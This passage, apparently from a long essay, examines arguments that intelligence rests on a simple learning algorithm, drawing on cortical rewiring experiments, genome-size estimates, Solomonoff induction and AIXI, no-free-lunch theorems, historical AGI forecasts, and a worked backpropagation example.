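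These differences weaken the argument but don't refute it. Two areas can differ in thickness, cell density and wiring and still adjust their synapses by the same learning rule, just as two artificial networks of different shapes can both learn by backpropagation. But the uniform appearance was the main reason to believe in a uniform algorithm, and without it the argument depends on experiments that make a piece of cortex perform a function it doesn't normally have.

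### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

The most famous of these experiments came from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000), Sharma, Angelucci and Sur operated on ferrets one day after birth, before the fibers that carry sensory signals had grown into the cortex. They destroyed one of the optic nerve's usual targets and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Fibers from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex through its ordinary connections.

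Once the animals were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns and recorded the activity of the auditory cortex. In a normal visual cortex, cells that prefer the same angle of stripe sit together, and these groups are arranged around central points like the vanes of a pinwheel. The rewired auditory cortex had developed a similar map. Its cells were as sharply tuned as those of a normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly, with 1.1 pinwheel centers per square millimeter instead of 4.5. The pattern of connections within the cortex had also changed and was now between that of a normal auditory cortex and that of a visual one. The main imaging results came from four rewired animals.

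To find out what the ferrets experienced, the laboratory rewired only one side of the brain in another group. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that these ferrets learned to go left for a light shown to the normal side and right for a sound. The researchers then showed a light to the rewired side alone. If activity in auditory cortex always feels like sound, the ferrets should have gone right, but they went left. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely eliminated this response to light.

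The experiment was elegant, but it tested vision only crudely. The ferrets could notice a light, and they could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, although less well than through the normal pathway. Nobody showed that they could recognize an object. Neural Networks and Deep Learning treats the result as only limited evidence for common principles of learning. Sur was also cautious, telling Reuters that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice", according to Bioprocess Online (2000).

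Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, go much further and argue that cortex never really changes its function, even early in life. They set three conditions for true reorganization: an area must receive a new input, perform a new computation on it, and thereby contribute to behavior. The ferret surgery supplied the new input, and the orientation map looks like a new computation, but no test showed that the animals used the map. Detecting a light requires only that a circuit respond to a signal, which auditory cortex does anyway. Makin and Krakauer also raise the unanswered question of whether the experiment would have worked if the fibers had gone to the prefrontal cortex, whose structure is less like that of the visual cortex.

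Their evidence from people is harder to dismiss. If young cortex could perform any function, babies who have a stroke around the time of birth should recover well, but most of them have lifelong disabilities. Some do develop normal language after damage to the left hemisphere, but their language areas then appear in the matching parts of the right hemisphere, which already respond to language in healthy people.

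Makin and Krakauer seem to me to concede more to Mountcastle than their title suggests.

They explain the ferret results by saying that sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the source of the signal, which is close to what Mountcastle proposed in 1978. They reject the further idea that any region can learn any function.

The main evidence for that further idea comes from people born blind. Their visual cortex responds to mental arithmetic and to spoken language, more strongly when the grammar is complex. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, conclude that young cortex can develop in very different directions. Makin and Krakauer reply that blindness may only amplify weak inputs that sighted people also have. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three conditions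 as a reasonable strict standard, but doubt that amplification can explain why the activity varies with task difficulty. They also report that the visual cortex of blind people keeps a rough map of the visual field that it has never used. Heredity apparently provides a layout, within which experience can considerably change what the cortex does.

Even a perfectly uniform cortex would not make the whole brain simple. Marvin Minsky, quoted in Neural Networks and Deep Learning, objected that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei with different architectures. The cerebellum, which is separate from the cortex and has a very different circuit, contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons.

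### A genome too small for the wiring

Michael Nielsen's version of the genome argument starts from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their DNA differs at about 125 million base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits to specify, and Nielsen assumed that half of the difference concerns the brain:

125 million × 2 bits × ½ = 125 million bits

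He compared this with a description of the brain's wiring, using ten numbers for each of 100 trillion connections. At 64 bits per number, this comes to

10¹⁴ × 10 × 64 bits ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits

which he rounded up to 7 × 10¹⁶. The wiring therefore takes about half a billion times as much information as the genetic difference. Nielsen concluded that the genome can specify only the broad architecture and basic principles of the brain, and that a group of people could hope to understand them.

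The obvious weakness of Nielsen's figure is that it leaves out everything humans share with chimpanzees, whose brains are already remarkable learning machines. He admitted this, and guessed that the most interesting principles lie in the difference between the two species. His main conclusion doesn't depend on this guess, because the whole human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which is still about ten million times too small to list the brain's wiring at his level of detail.

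Kurzweil reached a similar figure by another route. In a 2010 talk he began with the whole genome, about 800 million bytes, and estimated that removing the repetition would leave 50 million. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated the remaining 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. PZ Myers, a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota Morris, replied that Kurzweil did not understand the brain. Myers argued that nobody can read the brain's design off the genome, because the genome contains instructions for making proteins and for switching genes on and off, and a brain results only when billions of cells divide, move and signal to one another. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to read the design from the genome, and had used it only to set an upper limit on how much information the design contains.

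They were largely arguing about different things. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and a short program can rely on a large library. For the genome, that library is the cell, the chemistry of proteins and the conditions in which an embryo grows. It probably doesn't contain a vast amount of information about brains in particular, since the same machinery also builds livers and genes encode most of its parts. So Kurzweil's limit is reasonable as a limit on inherited information. But an engineer without a cell can't run the program, so 25 million bytes of instructions for an embryo aren't equivalent to a million lines of computer code.

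A short program can also be hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key fits on one line, but no computer could find it by trying every possibility. Evolution tested designs on whole animals for hundreds of millions of years. Cotra estimates that their nervous systems did about a hundred trillion times as much computing as developers use to train a leading model. A search that long can still produce a small genome. Researchers found a workable learning method within decades, however, so the length of evolution's search was a poor guide to the difficulty of theirs. They could reason about what to try next, and they did not need a machine that grows from an egg and runs on 20 watts.

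### Zador's bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, used almost the same arithmetic to argue for inborn abilities. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he counted only what it takes to say which neurons connect. Picking one target out of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so 100 trillion connections require

10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. (The problem arises only in large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome could list all their connections many times over.) Evolution therefore has to squeeze the wiring through what Zador called a genomic bottleneck, as a set of compact rules for growing circuits. He thought these rules account for most of what animals can do, including the spider that hatches ready to hunt, and that artificial networks should likewise start with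 more structure.

Zador and three colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They gave every unit in a large network a label, then trained a much smaller network to take the labels of two units and output the weight of the connection between them. They used the small network, which represents the genome, to generate all the large network's weights, then tested the large network before giving it any training of its own. Some networks could be compressed by several orders of magnitude and still perform almost as well as a fully trained network. On the harder problems, the compressed weights also helped the large network learn new tasks.

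In zebrafish, genes can wire a working visual circuit without practice. Dániel Barabási and colleagues (2024) raised larvae in a drug that silenced their neurons while the brain was developing. After the researchers washed the drug out, the fish could swim and followed moving stripes in the right direction 75 to 90% of the time.

Together, the two studies show that a compact description can hold finished skills as well as an ability to learn, which removes much of the support that the genome seemed to give the simple-algorithm claim. Neither shows how much of human thought is inborn. The size of a genome limits how much information an animal inherits, but it doesn't indicate whether that information describes a general learner or a large collection of instincts. Some spiders, for example, have genomes about as large as the human one. The limit is also loose, since 125 million bits would hold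 about 300 programs of a thousand lines each, the length Nielsen set as his test of simplicity.

Still, the genome argument does rule out inheriting a detailed store of knowledge on the scale of a large language model. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10¹² bits, more than 250 times the whole human genome. People must get most of their detailed knowledge after conception, just as a language model gets its knowledge from training data instead of from its code.

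### What Hawkins got right, and what he built

The prediction that one general method could replace many special ones has held up very well, and Ng was right to bet against hand-designed features. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network in which each part of the input can draw on information from every other part. They designed it for translation and wanted it to train quickly on many processors at once. Others soon found that it also worked on images cut into patches, on sound and on the movements of robots. In 2022 DeepMind trained a single transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks, and the same weights could caption a picture, play a video game and stack blocks with a robot arm.

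But nobody found the transformer by copying the cortex. The convolutional networks that dominated computer vision in the 2010s do owe their design to studies of the visual cortex, but the more general transformer has since replaced them in many uses. Antikythera's *Ourselves* lists several differences between artificial networks and brains, including that real neurons communicate in spikes and that backpropagation in its usual form is biologically implausible. The success of transformers is therefore weak evidence about the cortex, though it does show that a general learner can exist.

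Hawkins's forecasts have a mixed record. He put prediction at the center of intelligence, and language models learn by predicting. He expected engineers who wrote special rules for vision and grammar to fail, and other methods did replace theirs. Hawkins and Blakeslee also thought it would be far easier to build machines that surpass people at physics and mathematics than to build walking, talking robots, a forecast that looks very good in 2026. But Hawkins was wrong on the question that mattered most for his own research, whether progress in AI depended on understanding the brain. He denied that more computing power would solve AI's problems, and he expected simple neural networks to do no better than conventional programs until researchers understood the brain. Today's networks are less simple than those of 2004, but their designers did not develop them by working out how the cortex operates.

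In 2005 Hawkins co-founded a company, Numenta, to build machines on cortical principles. Its main system, hierarchical temporal memory, learned sequences and had modest use detecting unusual behavior in data streams such as server load. By 2023 Numenta was selling software that ran transformers more cheaply on ordinary processors. Hawkins had meanwhile revised his theory in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), in which every cortical column learns its own models of whole objects and the columns vote on what they are sensing. The Thousand Brains Project, which became an independent nonprofit in 2025, develops this idea in an open-source program called Monty, after Mountcastle. In tests published that year, Monty learned to recognize 77 household objects and their orientation by moving a simulated sensor over them. It could add new objects without forgetting old ones, and it needed far less computation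 than a transformer trained for the same job. Current AI systems are still bad at learning continuously from little data, so the project may yet prove useful, but none of the leading general-purpose models of 2026 came out of it.

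## The argument from the mathematics of universal prediction

Hawkins looked for the short learning program in the cortex, while Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, looked for it in probability theory. In 1960 he published a general method for predicting what comes next in any data. Putnam said in 1988 that logicians lacked roughly this kind of method. Solomonoff's method can be written in one line, and he later proved that its errors shrink toward zero. No computer can carry it out, but if the ideal method is that short, perhaps a practical approximation would be short too.

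### Weighing every program

Universal induction is prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. The data are a string of 0s and 1s, and an explanation is a program whose output begins with that string. Solomonoff imagined a computer that can run any program, and fed it coin flips instead of a program that somebody had written. A particular program of 10 bits turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and a program of 20 bits with probability of about one in a million. The probability of the data x is the chance that the output begins with x:

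M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

In her memoir of her husband, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, Grace Solomonoff (2026) connects this to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, and to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits.

Suppose the data are 01010101 and only three programs fit. (In reality there are infinitely many, and the lengths here are invented.)

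- "Repeat 01 forever" takes 10 bits.
- "Print 01 four times, then 1s forever" takes 15 bits.
- "Print 010101011, then 0s forever" takes 18 bits.

Their weights are in the ratio 256 to 8 to 1. The first program predicts a 0 and the other two predict a 1, so the probability of a 0 is 256/265, or 97%. If a 1 comes up, the first program is eliminated. The second has eight-ninths of the remaining weight, so the method gives another 1 a probability of 89%.

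In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on the errors this method makes. If a program of K bits generates the true probabilities, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to no more than about 0.35 × K on average, however long the data go on. For a 1,000-bit program the limit is about 350, so the errors must shrink toward zero as the data continue. The choice of computer has a limited effect, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another. But the translator can be long, and with little data the choice of computer can change the predictions considerably.

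Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs ever print x. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Solomonoff wrote that incomputability is "not a bug, it's a feature", because any method that a computer can finish must leave out some explanations altogether.

### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter, a researcher at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland, extended universal induction from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, receives observations and numerical rewards and tries to collect as much reward as possible up to some horizon. Before each action it considers every program that could be its environment, meaning every program that would have produced all its past observations and rewards in response to its past actions. It then scores every possible plan:

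score of a plan = sum, over those programs q, of 2^(−length of q) × total reward that q gives under the plan

AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again. Suppose two programs fit its history. The first is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and nothing for the right. The second is 12 bits long and predicts a reward of 3 for the right lever and nothing for the left. The second program has a quarter of the first's weight, so the right lever scores 0.75 against the left lever's 1, and AIXI pulls the left. If the second program predicted a reward of 5 for the right lever, AIXI would try that one instead.

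With infinite computing power, AIXI's very short description is enough for something like general intelligence, so one version of the simple-algorithm claim is nearly true. But Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen reference computer can make AIXI predict that any departure from a fixed routine leads to disaster, so it never departs from the routine and never tests the prediction.

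On a finite computer, which is the case that matters, the method needs an impractical amount of computation. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a certain time. With a limit of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there are roughly 10³⁰ programs to try. The Colossus 2 data center would need about 13 years to perform one operation on each, before the agent could take its first action.

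### A simple predictor can always be fooled

Shane Legg, Hutter's doctoral student, asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) whether any predictor that a computer can run is equally elegant. He defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that prints it, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. He proved that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time and data.

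For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the digits before it. The predictor therefore gets every digit wrong. But a program can print the sequence by running the predictor and flipping its answers, so the sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n can't fail on any of them, so this sequence must have complexity above n, and the predictor must have complexity of at least about n. Putnam had used the same trick in 1963 against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who had taught Solomonoff.

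Legg concluded that very powerful predictors are necessarily complex, but this doesn't refute the simple-algorithm claim. The theorem applies to predictors that must succeed on every sequence, including one constructed to defeat them. A learning program of a thousand lines, or about 400,000 bits, will certainly fail on some sequence of roughly that complexity. A person will also fail on some sequence if a computer could in principle simulate that person and always do the opposite of what he or she expects. Because the limit applies to people too, it can't show that human intelligence needs a complicated program.

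Legg's own paper contains a result that supports the opposite conclusion. One short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After n digits it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, keeps those that match the data so far, and copies the next digit from the first one on its list. By the thousandth digit it allows more steps than any physical process could perform, so nobody could produce the sequences it cannot learn. The predictor itself would also be impossible to run in practice. Neither result covers how quickly a learner improves with limited data and computing power, which is most of the problem for an engineer. Real data are also far more regular than the worst case, since neighboring parts of an image tend to look alike and people write sentences to be understood.

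Legg also showed that, beyond a certain complexity, no one can prove how powerful a given predictor is. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. That predictor would then have a short description, so it would not be complex. Legg therefore expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental, and deep learning did develop that way.

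### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, are another challenge to the idea of a general learner. Suppose four objects are each labeled 0 or 1, which gives 16 possible labelings. After a learner has seen three labels, two labelings remain, one with a 0 for the last object and one with a 1. If all labelings are equally likely, no learner can do better than guess. The same is true with a million objects, so every learning method has the same average performance on unseen cases across all possible problems. People often cite this as a reason to design a separate method for each field.

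The weak point of the no-free-lunch argument is that it gives every problem equal weight. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter observed that if every possibility is equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies are no evidence that the sky will be blue tomorrow. They replaced the equal weights with Solomonoff's, which favor structured problems without favoring any particular kind of structure. With these weights, some learners beat chance, though Lattimore and Hutter called this first result "extremely weak".

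Their second, more useful result concerns a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with the examples it has seen. If the true rule has a complexity of K bits and the learner sees a small, randomly chosen share of the objects, its error rate on the rest is at most about 2K divided by the number of examples, ignoring some constants. For a 500-bit rule and 50,000 examples, that limit is about 2%. The examples have to be varied, however. If the objects are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, each labelled with its first digit, and the learner sees only the eight that begin with 0, it will conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong.

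This learner is also incomputable, so the reply removes an objection to general learners but does not provide one that could run on a computer. Experiments have since strengthened the reply. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues at New York University found that language models are more likely to generate simple sequences than complex ones, even before training, when their weights are random. They also found that networks designed for images could learn regularities in tables of data unrelated to images. The world and the networks both seem to be biased toward simplicity, and a general learner needs only this shared bias to avoid the theorem's limits.

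### Solomonoff's timetable

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out seven milestones, starting with the Dartmouth workshop (Milestone A). He thought the theory in Milestone B could take 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25, and called it "the most critical bottleneck". Too few people were working on it, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, was drawing graduate students away.

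| Milestone | Solomonoff's date | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B: general theory of problem solving | Most likely 1987–2010 | No theory of the usable kind he described |
| C: machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5–10 years after B | Yes, by 2025, but without B |
| D: machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5–10 years after B | Largely, by about 2023, but without B |
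| E: problem solving near human level in mathematics, science and industry | A few years after C and D | Yes in mathematics, uneven elsewhere |
| F: capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | Unsettled |
| G: many times that capacity | About 2036 | Not yet due |

Solomonoff's central claim was that the later milestones depended on first finding a theory that covered learning, inventing new concepts, storing information and running on real computers. AIXI arrived within the range of dates he thought likely, but it can't run on real computers. The later milestones came anyway, so the claim was wrong. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, is a good example of Milestone C. In 2025 it improved part of the software used to train the Gemini models it runs on, which shortened their training by about 1%.

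Solomonoff was right that a machine would need to learn English. Words change meaning with context, sometimes subtly, and he thought programming all these nuances would be too hard for people to do well. He expected teachers to start the machine on very simple sentences, as with a child, and to combine learning with grammar and hand-written programs. Developers instead trained language models on enormous amounts of ordinary text, with hardly any grammar built in.

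His likely dates for Milestone E run from the mid-1990s to the early 2020s, so the milestone came a little late. He wanted to emphasize mathematics and science first, and the success is clearest in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days in November as the Riemann proof, including combinatorial conjectures that a 16-year-old high school student solved with an AI pipeline on her laptop. It adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

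Solomonoff guessed in 1985 that hardware with the power of a human brain would cost $10 million, and that the price would halve every four years. This gives about $300,000 in 2005 and $10,000 in 2025. In an afterthought he allowed that $10 million might be three to ten times too low. He gave no figure for the brain's computing power, but at the price of Hillis's Connection Machine, $10 million bought only about 1/350 of Moravec's estimate of that power. Prices then fell much faster than Solomonoff expected, halving about every 1.8 years between 1988 and 2025, so the two errors partly canceled. Like Moravec, he foresaw that training the first intelligent machine would be expensive and copying it cheap.

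The last two milestones rest on an equation. At $10 million each, 10,000 artificial computer scientists would have cost $100 billion in 1985, but only $100 million by 2025. From then on, the machines would help to make computers cheaper, which would pay for more machines. With c for the size of the research community, counting the machines, x for the computing power that a dollar buys and R for the rate of spending,

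growth rate of c = R × x

percentage growth rate of x = A × c

where Solomonoff set A so that a community of the 1985 size would double x every four years. The two together send c to infinity in a finite time. At $10 million a year this takes about 11 years, which gives 2036. Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations have broken down, and predicted only a hundredfold increase by then.

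The second equation is the doubtful one because it makes hardware progress proportional to the number of researchers. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If each improvement is harder than the last, growth may still be very fast, but it need not accelerate without limit. Solomonoff also overestimated the time needed for Milestone F, allowing ten years to build 10,000 copies. A company that has just trained a leading model already owns enough chips to run thousands of copies at once, though it is unclear whether those copies would amount to a research community.

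### Schmidhuber's theorems

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a director of IDSIA, gave his view of the next 25 years at a meeting for AI's fiftieth anniversary in 2006. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he acknowledged that AI textbooks had become a jumble of unrelated subjects and that the field seemed to need a unifying view of intelligence. He thought that "this view already exists", in the work of Solomonoff and Hutter. He also thought that AI was becoming a formal science and that its theorems "are for eternity", unlike heuristics, which are replaced each year.

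He thought practical progress came mostly from faster computers. Computing speed per euro had grown about a thousandfold each decade, and he saw few if any fundamental new algorithms in the 1990s and 2000s. A fast machine running a fairly standard program had beaten Kasparov, and simple statistical methods for speech and translation had started to work mainly because personal computers could now handle them. This is a fair description of those years and of much of the next decade, when older neural networks succeeded on bigger computers. It fits the years after 2017 less well, because the transformer was an important new design.

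He predicted that theory and practice would converge and, with faster hardware, yield "rather general" problem solvers that surpass most people in many commercially valuable fields by 2031. He called this prediction trivial because so many experts would agree with it. He also called it trivial to predict that computers would keep improving a thousandfold per decade. The forecast about problem solvers has done well five years before its deadline. The hardware forecast has failed for computing power per euro, which grew only about sixteenfold per decade at the rate Epoch AI measured from 2006 to 2021. Supercomputers did pass his figure of 10,000 brains, using Kurzweil's estimate of a brain's computing power, but only because companies spent so much on them.

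Theory and practice did not converge as Schmidhuber described. He had designed a "Gödel machine", which rewrites its own code whenever it finds a mathematical proof that the change will help, and he asked whether practical versions would start runaway self-improvement around 2031. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built a "Darwin Gödel Machine", a coding agent that rewrites itself and raised its score on a set of real software problems from 20% to 50%. It tests whether each change works instead of requiring a proof.

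Schmidhuber's more practical advice was much better. He conceded that the universal methods had not yet produced feasible general problem solvers, and argued that the future of AI depended on learning from sequences. He recommended recurrent neural networks, especially the long short-term memory network that he and Sepp Hochreiter had published in 1997. Transformers later replaced these networks in language models, but language models still learn from sequences, as he had expected. He also placed a "historic singularity" around 2040, based on a list of historical turning points, each of which seems to come after half the previous interval. He warned that because he was born in 1963, he might be choosing the pattern to suit his own life expectancy.

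### Legg's dates

From 1999 onward, Legg predicted that roughly human-level AI would arrive around 2025. At the end of 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of his probability distribution, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that skeptics would deny that human-level AI had arrived.

Legg had written his doctoral thesis on AIXI, but he didn't mention it in his reasons for these dates. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 (the first officially did so in 2022), and thought the obstacle would then be finding the right algorithms, not computing power. He saw good evidence that the brain uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, in much the same way as existing computer programs, which suggested that it belonged in a general AI.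 He considered the cortex the hard part and doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon, but guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early kind of many-layered neural network) and similar methods would produce models powerful enough to take over its role.

That was an excellent guess about the kind of system that would work, although the particular methods Legg listed had mostly fallen out of use by the end of 2019. By then OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a layered network that could generate passable prose. Developers added reinforcement learning later, in post-training.

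Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, objected that equally capable people disagreed widely, so Legg needed a good reason for giving 90% probability to an 18-year window. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and machine learning, and that those he had asked gave similar dates. He may have later come to agree in part, since in a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

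At the end of 2011 Legg kept his main forecast and added that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Gato, from DeepMind, the company he had co-founded in 2010, came closest, but it appeared more than two years late and could not process sound.

Legg's main forecast has barely moved. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he still gives 2028, here for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. As of December 2026, 2025 has passed without agreement that human-level AI exists, though several prominent people say it does. Few dated forecasts from the 2000s look better. But a single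 forecast is little evidence of whether his 90% range was sensible, and no evidence for AIXI.

### Language models as compressors

The strongest case for the theory came after language models started to work. A predictor that assigns probability p to the next symbol can encode that symbol in about −log₂(p) bits. Apart from the units, this is the loss that developers minimize in pretraining. Training a language model therefore teaches it to compress text, and universal induction favors short descriptions.

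In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43% of their original size and recorded speech to 16%, compared with 59% for PNG, a standard image format, and 30% for FLAC, a standard audio format. The model's ability to find patterns in text had apparently carried over to very different data. The following year, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about thirty language models and found that average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed new text.

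But these results leave out the size of the compressor. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so storing one gigabyte of text this way takes far more space than storing the text uncompressed. One reply is to count the training code instead of the weights, because someone with the same code can repeat the training while decoding the data and never needs to receive the weights. Counted this way, a language model is a short program plus a great deal of computing, which is very close to the simple-algorithm claim.

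Other researchers have tried to get closer to Solomonoff's method. Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs, the same mixture that Solomonoff's formula describes. Larger networks predicted this output better, and some of what they learned transferred to other tasks. In 2025 Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei argued that ordinary language models are already computable approximations to Solomonoff induction. The word "approximation" is loose here, because nobody can calculate the ideal answer and measure how far a model is from it.

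A more serious objection is that people connected the theory to language models after the models had succeeded. Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation. In 2023, five years after OpenAI's first GPT model, the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave a well-known lecture that explained learning from unlabeled data as compression. Compression also can't explain why transformers do so much better than the crude word-counting models of the 1990s, because every program that assigns probabilities to text is a compressor.

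The objection is only partly right, because Hutter had publicly made the connection much earlier. In 2006 he launched a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, arguing that a program must understand text to compress it well. He had chosen the right goal more than a decade before large language models, but the prize did not lead to them. Its rules counted the program's size toward the score and limited its computing power, which excluded very large networks.

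Systems derived directly from the theory stayed small. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a computable approximation to AIXI that learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man, which was impressive for a single program. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo later searched ahead in a similar way, but its strength came from deep neural networks, which the AIXI approximation did not use. The theory clearly defined the goal for researchers and perhaps gave Legg some of the confidence to start a company, but the methods that reached the goal came mostly from elsewhere.

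The theory drew attention away from neural networks at least once. In the early 1950s Marvin Minsky was working on ways to make them learn. He recalled in 2010 that after Solomonoff showed him his ideas about inductive inference, "these completely replaced my older approach".

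## The argument from small neural networks that worked

The researchers who stayed with neural networks had no general theory like Solomonoff's. They argued that because a learning rule had worked on small problems, a larger network with more data should do much more. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, made this argument for his perceptron in the late 1950s, and it failed. The argument fared better for backpropagation, which had only small successes in 1986 but is now used to train every leading language model.

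### What a perceptron cannot learn

A perceptron classifies pictures as belonging to a category or not. Each of its detectors outputs 1 or 0 based on part of the picture. The machine computes a weighted sum of these outputs and places the picture in the category if the sum passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights but not the detectors. Minsky and Papert estimated in *Perceptrons* (1969) that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with such machines. The machines usually did well on very simple problems and much worse on harder ones, and making them bigger seldom helped much.

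Minsky and Papert wanted to know which categories a perceptron could learn at all. One of their theorems concerns perceptrons whose detectors each see only a small region. No such perceptron can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof uses a long figure whose two ends are too far apart for any detector to see both:

- The original figure is in two pieces, so the total must be below the threshold, say by 1.
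- Redrawing the left end joins the pieces. The detectors there must therefore raise the total by more than 1.
- Redrawing only the right end also joins them, so the detectors on that side must add more than 1 too.
- Redrawing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces again. But both increases now apply, the total is more than 1 above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly answers that the figure is connected.

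The same reasoning shows why a single weighted sum can't detect whether two binary digits differ, the problem that took Papert's example network 2,232 rounds of training. Minsky and Papert extended the theorem to detectors that take input from a limited number of points anywhere in the picture. For a picture of 100 by 100 points, each detector would need input from many hundreds of them. Some categories that seem just as hard are easy, such as whether a figure has a dent, for which detectors that take input from three points each are enough.

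These theorems are correct, but they apply to machines with fixed, limited detectors and one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had no such theorem for networks that learn their own detectors, though they did offer the more general opinion that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

### How backpropagation works

To learn its own detectors, a network needs hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. The training data include the correct outputs but not the correct values for the hidden units, so the learning rule has to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. Several people had found a way to do this by the early 1980s. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method widely known in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), and emphasized that it could create useful new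 features, which the perceptron's rule could not do.

Take a network with one input, two hidden units called A and B, and one output. Each hidden unit passes on its total if that is positive, and otherwise passes on 0. The input is 1 and the right output is also 1. With the old weights in the table, A passes on 0.5 and B passes on 1, so the output is

0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0

If the error is half the squared difference from the right answer, it comes to 0.5.

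| Connection | Old weight | Slope of the error | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to A | 0.5 | −2 | 0.7 |
| Input to B | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A to output | 2 | −0.5 | 2.05 |
| B to output | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |

The computer now works backward. At the output, the slope of the error is the actual output minus the right one, or −1. Multiplying this by the signals from A and B gives the slopes for the two output weights, −0.5 and −1. Multiplying it by the old output weights gives the slopes for the hidden units themselves, which are −2 for A and 1 for B. A should therefore respond more strongly and B more weakly. Because the input is 1, the slopes for the input weights are the same. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights give

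0.7 × 2.05 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = 0.625

and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.07.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so processing a token takes about three times as much computing in training as it does when the finished model runs. Without the backward pass, the computer could change one weight at a time and run the network again to measure the effect, but a model with 100 billion weights would need 100 billion runs for every training step.

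### The demonstrations of 1986 and 1987

*Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) collected the work of a group of psychologists and computer scientists in San Diego. Their main idea was that intelligence emerges from the interactions of many simple units. They put less faith in computing speed than Moravec did, observing that a Cray supercomputer could do 100 million multiplications a second but showed no natural intelligence.

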